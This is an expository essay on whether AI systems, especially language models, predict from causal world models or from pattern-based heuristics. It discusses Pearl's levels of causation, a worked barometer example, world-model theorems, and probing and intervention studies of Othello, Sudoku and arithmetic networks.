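# Causal models and pattern-based representations in AI predictions

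## What it means to predict from a causal model or from patterns

An AI system makes a prediction by using information about a situation to form an expectation about something it has not observed. It can do this with two different kinds of internal representation. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on its causes, which can be used to compute the effect of changing any of them. A *pattern-based representation* has no separate parts for causes, and the whole configuration of a case, including its particular content, cues the prediction. For example, one doctor might expect a fever to drop because the antibiotic kills the bacteria causing it, while another might expect the same because similar patients usually get better within a few days. Their predictions would differ if the antibiotic were unavailable, because only the first is based on what the drug does.

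Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict from a causal model or from patterns. Some hold that a network must learn a model of the world to predict accurately, others that it predicts from patterns, and others that one system does both. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that the same system can strike one researcher as genuinely intelligent and another as a pattern-matching device. They attribute part of the disagreement to words like "reasoning" and "understanding", which authors use in different senses. The words "model" and "causal" create at least as much confusion.

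### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that learns from text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *next-token prediction*, the model computes a probability for each token that could follow the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" might get the highest probability. To write a passage, the model adds a likely token to the text, then predicts again from the longer text.

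A *forecast* is a claim, usually with a probability attached, about an event in the world whose outcome nobody knows yet. For example, a forecast might give a 40% chance that a central bank cuts its rate by March. A language model writes its forecasts as tokens, but we check them against what happens in the world, whereas we check its next-token predictions against text.

A network trained to predict next tokens may be able to do more than predict them. To infer that it can't is to mistake its training objective for a full description of what it does, an error Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Researchers have to run experiments on the trained network to find out what it does.

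The network consists of *neurons*, simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed function. The neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer passes its results to the next. Training sets the weights. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. If a network tracks the air pressure in a weather report, researchers would look for that information in the activations.

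*Superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes individual features harder to find because they overlap and can interfere with each other. A single neuron might respond to air pressure, French verbs and baseball scores, so checking neurons one by one may not reveal a "pressure neuron".

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given quantity from a network's activations. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one variable, in the world or inside a network, made to see what effect it has.

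Many models also produce *written reasoning* (a chain of thought) before the answer. Like the answer, it consists of tokens, and anyone can read it without a probe.

### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the formal idea with a gas grill. The variables include whether the gas is on, where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether someone has pressed the igniter, and how well the meat cooks (0 for raw, 3 for well done). Three equations connect them:

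- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The equations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but it omits how they depend on each other, which the equations specify.

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to low by some outside means, regardless of the knob and igniter. To work out the result, we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. Replacing one equation in this way is called an intervention. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes in a causal model pass only from causes to effects.

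The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work shaped much of this formalism, sorts questions into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives an everyday case of each:

- *Association*, or seeing. A customer buys toothpaste; how likely is she to buy floss? The notation is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$.
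- *Intervention*, or doing. What happens to sales if the shop doubles the price? Pearl writes this $P(y \mid do(x))$. Old sales records do not answer it, because earlier price rises may have come about in quite different circumstances.
- *Counterfactual*, or imagining. Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary; what would he earn had he finished? The notation is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, where $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened.

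Information from a higher level is enough to answer questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Even a perfect controlled experiment leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered, because nobody can observe how a patient who received a drug would have fared over the same week without it.

In 2018 Pearl concluded that the learning machines of the day were limited to association, the bottom level. The ordering of the questions depends on the information available to a learner, not on his conclusion about those particular systems. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly pairs the bottom level with learning from fixed data, and the middle level with "multi-armed bandits", programs that try out actions and learn from the rewards.

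### A barometer and a storm

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. The example goes back to Jeffrey (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. Some invented numbers show why the needle's lack of effect matters.

Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. The barometer reads low with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 otherwise.

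In an example of 10,000 days, the pressure is low on 3,000, and the needle reads low on 2,850 of those. On the other 7,000 days, the needle reads low in error on 350, for a total of 3,200 days with a low reading. Storms follow on 80% of the 2,850 days and 10% of the 350, or 2,315 days in all. So someone who *sees* a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 2,315 / 3,200, or about 72%.

Now suppose someone *forces* the needle down. The reading no longer gives any information about the pressure, which is low with probability 0.3, as on any other day. The chance of a storm is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

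With $L$ standing for the state of the pressure, $B$ for a low reading and $S$ for a storm, the two calculations look like this:

$$P(S \mid B) = \sum_L P(S \mid L)\,P(L \mid B) \qquad P(S \mid do(B)) = \sum_L P(S \mid L)\,P(L)$$

Both forecasts use the same chance of a storm at each pressure. They differ in the probability of low pressure, which an observed low reading raises to 89% and a forced one leaves at 30%. The 72% is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome given that another event is observed. The 31% is a *causal forecast*, the probability of the outcome if someone brings that event about and leaves other things alone.

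A pattern learner with only a long record of readings and storms gets the 72% exactly right by counting, without any notion of pressure. A causal model gives the same figure and also gives the 31%, which does not appear among the low readings in the record.

The person forcing the needle must act independently of the pressure. If she checks the sky first and pushes the needle down only on gloomy days, low readings and storms will still occur together even though the needle doesn't cause the storms, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* covers in detail. The causal model must also be the right one. Records of pressure, needle and storm fit the true graph, with arrows running from the pressure to the other two, but they fit equally well a graph in which the needle moves the pressure and the pressure brings the storm. On that mistaken graph,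 forcing the needle down gives a 72% chance of a storm. The probabilities alone cannot show which graph is right, though knowing the order of events can help. A pattern learner could also produce the correct 31% if its records included plenty of days, marked as such, on which somebody had forced the needle, whereas the causal model doesn't need such days.

The example also has a counterfactual. The needle read low and a storm came. If somebody had held the needle up, the storm would still have come, because the needle is not one of the storm's causes and everything else about that day stays the same.

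| Level | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle reads low. Will there be a storm? | $P(S \mid B)$ | 72% |
| Intervention | Someone forces the needle down. Will there be a storm? | $P(S \mid do(B))$ | 31% |
| Counterfactual | The needle read low and a storm came. Would it have come with the needle held up? | $P(S_{\text{up}} \mid B, S)$ | 100% |

Two measures used to score forecasts are calibration and the Brier score. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 72% chance of a storm, a storm comes about 72% of the time. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

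A forecaster who ignores the barometer and gives a 31% chance of a storm every day is perfectly calibrated, because storms come on 31% of all days. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.21. A second forecaster who says 72% when the barometer is low and 12% otherwise is also calibrated, but she scores about 0.13 because the Brier score also reflects the extra information she uses. On days when nobody touches the needle, neither calibration nor the Brier score can show whether she has a causal model or a table of past frequencies. On days when someone forces the needle down, she will score about 0.38 if she still says 72%, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

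### Mental models and patterned responses

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One translates a situation into symbols, manipulates the symbols, and translates the result back. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations to reproduce the rise and fall of the water at a given place.

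Later accounts of mental models require the model to resemble the situation more closely. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, call a mental model "iconic", meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to that of the situation it represents, and that conclusions emerge from the relations in it. Both traditions use *mental model* to mean an internal representation that keeps the structure of a situation and can be run forward to predict what happens next.

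The tide predictor predicts high water very well, but it is not a causal model. Johnson-Laird and Ragni point out that its structure does not resemble the earth, the moon and the tides. It has no part that someone could adjust to learn how a heavier moon would change the tides.

The term *world model* is even looser. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell (2025) collects several definitions from the AI literature, only some of which require causal structure. It is safer to use the broad sense, in which a world model is a network's internal representation of the entities, states and rules of its domain, whether or not that representation is causal. Mitchell also describes a useful ranking by Jacob Andreas of MIT, based on the questions a model can be used to answer. For the solar system, a look-up table gives only stored answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery,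 a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where they will be tomorrow. An orrery and a simulator could give the same predictions of the planets' positions for centuries, but only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier.

The idea of prediction from patterns comes from connectionism, the research tradition that explains thought by networks of simple units without explicit rules. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) traces it to work by David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986. On this view, the input activates stored knowledge at many levels of abstraction at once, and the whole network settles on a response. Background knowledge about the particular things involved comes in automatically. Pattern matching in this sense need not be crude, and its defenders do not regard it as a fallback for when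 real reasoning fails.

Prediction from patterns includes crude cases. A *heuristic* is a cue that helps to predict the right answer without carrying out the full rule. Mitchell recalls a network for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in its training data more often had one beside them. The ruler helped to predict malignancy in that data, but removing it would not cure a patient, just as moving a barometer's needle would not change the weather. A heuristic of this kind can also fail on *unfamiliar cases*, inputs unlike those in training.

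Many authors distinguish structured models from patterns by *role-filler independence*. A system has this property if it represents a relation the same way regardless of which objects fill its roles. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, list it among six properties of a "language of thought", a format in which minds combine symbols much as sentences combine words. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same role of lover, whoever fills it, and both represent John in the same way. A map does not fully have this property, because moving the marker for a tree also changes what the marker conveys about the tree's position relative to everything else.

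Studdiford and Lupyan test this idea with two questions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, where is Chicago now? If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, where is the painting now? Both are still to the north, and the questions should be equally easy for a system that represents "north of" independently of the objects it relates. They differ in difficulty for a pattern-based system, because "Chicago" evokes a landscape with fixed compass points, while "painting" evokes a room, where people seldom think in compass points.

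Role-filler independence is a useful mark, but it is given too much weight. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list mental models and graphical models as formats distinct from a language of thought. The causal model of the barometer has three fixed variables and no roles that different things can fill, yet it still gives the 31%. A system could also represent "north of" with perfect consistency without representing what causes what. Sensitivity to content is therefore evidence against an abstract representation of a relation, but only weak evidence about whether a system represents causes. It also doesn't set machines apart from people. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human thinking fits role-filler independence poorly too.

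### Does it exist, is it in use, is it causal?

People who say a network "has a causal model" often conflate three questions: whether the network contains a structured representation, whether its prediction uses that representation, and whether the representation's content is causal.

Suppose a network trained on weather records forecasts storms from barometer readings. Researchers train a probe that can read the air pressure from the network's activations, although nothing in the input is labeled as pressure. This shows that the network represents pressure, but the forecast might not use that representation. The researchers then alter the activations that encode pressure, and the storm forecast changes as it should, which shows that the forecast does use it.

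Now the input states that somebody is holding the needle down. The network still infers low pressure from the low needle and uses that inference to forecast 72%. It gets the intervention wrong even though it relies on an internal variable for pressure, because it doesn't represent that the needle normally depends on the pressure and that holding the needle down stops this dependence. A network can also fail by using a shortcut for its daily forecasts, even if it represents the right causal structure and uses it when a question mentions forcing the needle.

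Calling an encoding "causal" can mean that it affects a network's output or that it represents causes. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) uses the word in the first sense when discussing a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It calls the network's encoding of the board "causal" because changing the encoding changed the predicted moves. The weather network shows that an encoding can affect the output without representing causes.

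A causal explanation in a language model's written reasoning does not prove that its activations contain a causal model. The model may write that falling pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, yet still give a 72% chance of a storm when the needle has been forced. Sentences about barometers and pressure are common in text, and a model can reproduce them as a pattern. The lack of a causal explanation does not rule out a causal model either, since a network could use pressure in its computation without mentioning it.

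Sometimes, though, the written reasoning affects the answer. A language model takes its own earlier tokens as input for the later ones, so a model that writes out the three variables, removes the link from pressure to needle and does the calculation may reach 31% because it wrote those lines. In that case, part of the causal model is in the text. One way to check is to change a line of the reasoning, for instance by setting the chance of low pressure to 0.6 instead of 0.3, and see whether the answer moves from 31% to 52%.

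## The case that accurate prediction requires a learned model of the world

Many regularities in text come from processes in the world. A match report exists because two teams played, and a weather log exists because somebody read the instruments. A system that predicts text as well as possible therefore has to keep track of those processes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 interview, saying that to predict the next token well is to understand the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and call the intuition natural but not formal.

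If two passages make different continuations likely, a predictor that ends up in the same internal state after both will make the same forecast for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. The best possible predictor is therefore in different states after any two passages with different likely continuations. The difference may not matter for the next word. If a character leaves her keys at the office on page 3, this hardly affects the rest of the sentence, but it does affect what happens at her front door on page 20. A network trained only to predict the next token still benefits from keeping this information, because it will eventually have to predict the later tokens too.

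This argument applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry forward only their current state. Most language models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens in their input. A transformer could ignore the keys on page 3 and look back for them when it reaches page 20. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

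A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves between states nobody can see and emits a visible symbol at each step. Suppose a machine has two states. It prints H with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise prints T. After each letter, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer knows these probabilities but sees only the letters.

She starts with even odds on the two states and sees an H. Her probability for state 1 rises to

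$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

The machine may then switch, which lowers the probability to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68. Her forecast for another H is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64.

Her *belief state* is the pair of probabilities she now gives to the two hidden states, 0.68 and 0.32. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the chances of printing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is

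$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For the letter H, the table has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Starting from even odds, the top of the fraction is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives 0.68 and 0.32 again.

Predicting the next letter requires tracking the order of earlier letters, not just their counts. The chance that the next letter is H is 0.50 after H then T, but 0.55 after T then H, because the more recent letter is better evidence about the machine's current state. So the observer needs to know how the machine works and keep inferring which state it is in. Shai and colleagues stress that prediction therefore requires more than generation, because the machine can print letters without inferring anything.

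The argument is about the best possible predictor, but a slightly worse one can be much simpler. If the observer ignores the letters and always gives H its overall chance of 55%, her expected Brier score is 0.248. It falls to 0.237 if she uses only the last letter, 0.234 with the last two and 0.232 with the last three. A network trained on this machine would gain only a little accuracy by tracking the belief state rather than memorising what tends to follow each short string. The gain is larger for processes in which old information matters for longer.

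Even perfect belief tracking does not require a causal model. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of symbols, just as two different causal graphs fitted the same records of pressure, needle and storm. The argument from prediction therefore supports a world model only in the broad sense. An argument for a causal model needs a stronger requirement, such as that the predictor stay accurate when somebody intervenes.

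### Agents that cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about this demand. They describe the world as a set of variables with a causal graph. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the variables. They assume that the decision doesn't change the variables that determine the utility. This holds for a weather forecast, but it may fail for a forecast of a bank run, which can help cause one. They also assume that no single decision rule is best for every distribution of the variables.

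*Local interventions* then change the world. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value, shifts it by a fixed amount or flips it, regardless of the other variables. The intervention can also be chosen at random with known odds. The agent knows what kind of change was made but does not train in the changed world.

If the agent decides optimally under every such change, then for almost all tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its payoff, directly or through what the agent observes. This includes variables the agent never sees. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. If the agent's payoff is at most $\delta$ below the best possible, its decisions still yield an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the model's error grows in proportion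 to $\delta$, and the model may omit some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. In a thought experiment based on the barometer example, an agent earns 1 for correctly calling "storm" or "no storm" and 0 for a wrong call. It sees no instruments. With probability $q$ somebody forces the needle down, and otherwise somebody forces a storm to happen. If $p$ is the chance of a storm when the needle is forced down, the overall chance of a storm is $qp + (1 - q)$. With $p = 0.31$, the agent should call "storm" until $q$ reaches 0.5 / 0.69, or about 0.725, and "no storm" after that. An onlooker who doesn't know $p$ can vary $q$, watch for the switch and solve for $p$, which gives the causal forecast of 31%.

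An agent that treated the forced needle as an ordinary low reading would put $p$ at 72% and call a storm at every value of $q$, so it would do badly whenever $q$ was close to 1. The onlooker can repeat the procedure with the needle forced high, find 31% again and conclude that the needle has no effect on storms. Forcing the pressure itself would give 80% when low and 10% when high, so the pressure does affect them.

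I think the theorem partly assumes its conclusion, since an agent that decides correctly when the needle is forced has already shown that it can answer causal questions. But the theorem also shows that one kind of decision is enough to reveal the whole graph behind the payoff, including the links between hidden variables. It also implies that if a system is trained on records alone, and those records fit two causal graphs equally well, no amount of training on them can guarantee good decisions under every intervention. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not make the model learnable.

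### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem in which the environment stays fixed and the agent's goals vary. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

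Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when $n = 51$ and at most 0.05 when $n = 201$. For an agent that succeeds half as often, the error is at most 0.07 when $n = 201$. We can therefore use long goals to infer a lot about what even a mediocre agent must have learned.

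Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. An agent must press the button 100 times, and we let it choose between two goals. Either the door must open at most $r$ times, or it must open more than $r$ times. When $r$ is small, a competent agent chooses "more than $r$". It switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches about 30, the median number of openings, so we can infer the 30% from its choices even though it never states a probability.

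Richens and colleagues prove, however, that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To choose the action most likely to open a door right now, such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to work.

Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with interventions. If two features of the environment change at the same time, the transition probabilities generally don't show which one affects the other, and an agent can plan well without knowing. It would need to know which one affects the other if somebody started to force one of the features.

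Real agents don't perform equally well on all goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the recovered model's error. The model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing the single guarantee with separate ones for particular transitions. If an agent performs well on goals built around a transition, the error for that transition is bounded.

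Both theorems concern what an outsider could infer from an agent's behaviour, not how the agent works internally. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would meet the theorems' conditions as well as a simulator would. No network could store such a table for a large world, which is a good reason to expect something more compact, but researchers have to examine the network's activations to find out what form it takes.

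### Belief states in a network's activations

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on letters generated by hidden Markov models, so the researchers knew the correct belief state after every sequence. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal, a shape whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

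The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually over training and also appeared in the 80% of the data that they left out of the fit, so it is unlikely to be an accident of fitting. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

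The Mess3 results cannot show whether the network tracks beliefs or only next-letter forecasts, because each is a linear function of the other. The same is true of the two-state machine above, where the chance of an H is always 0.3 plus half the probability of state 1. Another process prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast of the next bit, but the network represented them differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and those between next-bit forecasts much less well (0.31). This geometry was split across several layers.

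This is good evidence that training on next tokens can produce more than next-token information. It doesn't show that the network used the belief states, since Shai and colleagues did not intervene on them. Accurate prediction also doesn't require representing the belief states linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process perfectly without doing so.

Two years later, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on six openly available language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. Each language model received prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study, and had to learn each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

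They also replaced the activations for one belief state with those for another over the last ten letters, and the predictions moved towards what the new belief state implied. Putting in a random belief state had no such effect. The smallest model gave weaker results.

For each family of processes, the 9-billion-parameter model typically predicted about as well as a forecaster who remembers only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations usually contained enough information for better predictions, so some of that information doesn't reach the output. They had also chosen processes that the models predict well, and they acknowledge that their interventions may work mainly through the part of the belief state that fixes the next letter. Still, their results answer the objection that belief states appear only in toy networks trained for the purpose. *Beliefs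 in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to agents that infer hidden states from their own actions as well as their observations.

### A network that learned Othello

In a board game where both players see everything, the position determines which moves can follow. Shai and colleagues observe that a perfect predictor's belief states would therefore correspond to board positions. A network trained on lists of moves should then contain a representation of the board, and Kenneth Li and colleagues had already looked for such a representation in 2022.

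Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes Othello-GPT, a network trained on 20 million simulated games of Othello. Players of Othello place black and white tiles on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing tiles they surround. The simulated games were sequences of legal moves made without strategy, and the network received only the names of the squares, with no information about a board, colours or turns. After training, nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

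Li and colleagues trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while probes that were themselves small neural networks reached about 98% accuracy. Mitchell was unimpressed, because a probe that powerful might reconstruct the board from a stored list of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", depending on who had just moved, and linear probes were right 99.5% of the time. The network had encoded the board in a simple way, but by player rather than by colour. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

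Richens and Everitt point out that altering the encoded board changes the predicted moves even when the new position is unlike any in training. This is some evidence that the predictions do not come from memorised games.

In 2024 students in a training programme run by Nanda examined how the network works out the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron responded when somebody had just played A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it then marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Another treated B4 as empty if B4 had not been played before A4. Some rules are wrong in some positions and some contradict each other, but added together they nearly always give the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". When Mitchell wrote about the work in 2025, it was a blog post that had not been peer reviewed, as far as she knew.

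I don't think the re-analysis overturns the earlier results. The network still represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. The students' finding does undermine the idea that it also learned the short rule a human player knows, which is to flip whatever you surround. That rule would work just as well on a 10×10 board, but a neuron devoted to A4, B4 and C4 wouldn't help with the new squares.

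### A network that learned Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found a representation that follows the rules of a puzzle more closely. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, in which each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box of an 81-cell grid. The model completed 97.5% of 150,000 new grids correctly.

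The researchers first looked for the Sudoku grid cell by cell, as in the Othello work, but linear probes identified the digit in each cell only about 80% of the time. They then used 243 probes, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box, to test whether the digit was already there. In the middle layers, these probes were perfectly accurate. A solver needs this information because a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box.

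To check that the network uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered its activations in 300 positions to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the row, column and box. The network's preferred move changed in about 99% of cases. In the layers where the effect was strongest, roughly three quarters of the new moves were still legal on the real grid, so the change had not simply disrupted the network's processing.

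They could also follow much of the computation from start to finish. Parts of the middle layers lower the scores of digits already present in a particular row, column or box and raise those of missing digits. In the last layer, 91 neurons detect cells with only one possible digit left. Each neuron responds to a single cell, and together they cover all 81. When one fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. The network then picks the correct digit because that digit nearly always had the highest score of the nine already. Turning off the neuron for the cell the network was about to fill cut the probability of the correct move by 0.59 on average but barely affected other cells with one possible digit.

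This network is harder to call a bag of heuristics, because its parts correspond to the rules of the puzzle and work together in an orderly way. Still, a person would state one general rule, that any cell with one option left must take that option, while the network has a separate detector for each cell. The same network can therefore contain both a structured state and many local rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one network and one puzzle, so we don't know how common this arrangement is.

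### From closed games to open text

Othello and Sudoku are unusually favourable settings for finding world models. The rules never change, the moves or clues determine the whole state, and a computer can produce millions of correct examples. Hardly any real forecasting problems are like this. Someone predicting an election, for example, has incomplete and biased reports, and the relevant rules may change before the vote.

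Defenders of world models can reply that these experiments were meant only to show that prediction alone can lead a network to represent a state that nobody described to it, which critics might have thought impossible. I find this convincing, but it doesn't tell us how complete or accurate such a representation will be in a larger domain. For example, a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan gave mostly valid directions without having learned a coherent street map.

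The difference in scale also makes it harder to extrapolate from these experiments to language models. The processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states, so a full belief state fitted easily into the activations. For natural language, they expect a full belief state to need more dimensions than the network has. If so, a language model that tracks the world would have to compress its belief state by dropping some distinctions. Training favours the distinctions that help predict the training text, which may not be the ones that matter for a forecast about something new.

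## The case that prediction rests on patterns

A network that cannot hold a full model of the world still has to make predictions. In the strongest version of the pattern-matching view, it predicts from patterns because that is how neural networks, including human brains, solve problems. Studdiford and Lupyan defend this version, quoting Margolis's 1990 claim that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues".

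Their argument starts from the problems people usually face. An abstract model works well for a problem like Sudoku, where a few rules apply to every digit alike, but everyday problems depend more on particulars. Whether a dropped glass breaks depends on the thickness of the glass, the floor and the height of the fall, so someone who ignores these details misses most of what decides the outcome. Studdiford and Lupyan add that people struggle with tasks that do require abstraction, such as syllogisms and arithmetic, and often need diagrams or pen and paper to do them.

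People who know a rule don't always use it. In a 2013 study by Lupyan, people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd, and many who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400. A system that only checked the last digit would treat the two numbers alike.

On this view, language models do more than repeat causal statements from their training text, because they can combine learned patterns in situations that no text describes. But these patterns are approximate, which is a problem when an answer has to be exact.

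### Exact answers from rough cues

Suppose a network has to complete "47 + 28 =". One group of neurons responds to the rough size of the sum and favours every answer from 70 to 79. Another responds to the final digits, 7 and 8, and favours every answer ending in 5. Only 75 gets support from both groups.

A language model gives each possible token a score, called a *logit*, and the token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score. Say the candidates are the numbers from 0 to 999, and each group adds $b$ to the scores of the answers it favours. Then 75 scores $2b$. Another 108 numbers score $b$ (nine in the seventies and 99 that end in 5), and the other 891 score 0, so

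$$P(75) = \frac{e^{2b}}{e^{2b} + 108\,e^{b} + 891}$$

With $b = 2$, the probability of 75 is only about 3%, but it is the most likely answer. With $b = 10$, its probability is 99.5%. A network can therefore assign almost all of the probability to the exact sum even though neither group of neurons computes it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a mechanism of this kind in Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), one pathway estimates the rough size of the result and another works out its last digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts this mixture of estimates and memorised facts with the clean digit-by-digit methods that small networks learn when trained only on arithmetic.

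### The arithmetic study of 2024

The best-known evidence for this account came a little earlier, from models released between 2021 and 2024. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They used bare prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and kept only prompts that a model completed correctly.

To find which components mattered, the researchers recorded the activations for an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied them into the run on "226 – 68 =" one component at a time. A component mattered if copying its activations shifted the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few *attention heads*, components that move information from one token's position to another, brought the numbers and the minus sign together at the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then raised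 the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

Many of these neurons fired in response to a recognisable pattern. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others responded to a particular remainder, for instance by firing when the first number was even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

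Nikankin and colleagues then turned off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. It didn't fall further partly because neurons of other types also supported each answer. In Pythia, another of the models, they turned off 25 neurons per layer that matched the prompt, drawn from several types. This brought accuracy close to zero, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

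The researchers called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", the name students had earlier given to the local rules in Othello-GPT, and described it as something between an algorithm and a memorised table. The mechanism also explains some of Llama's errors. The prompts Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined effect in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker.

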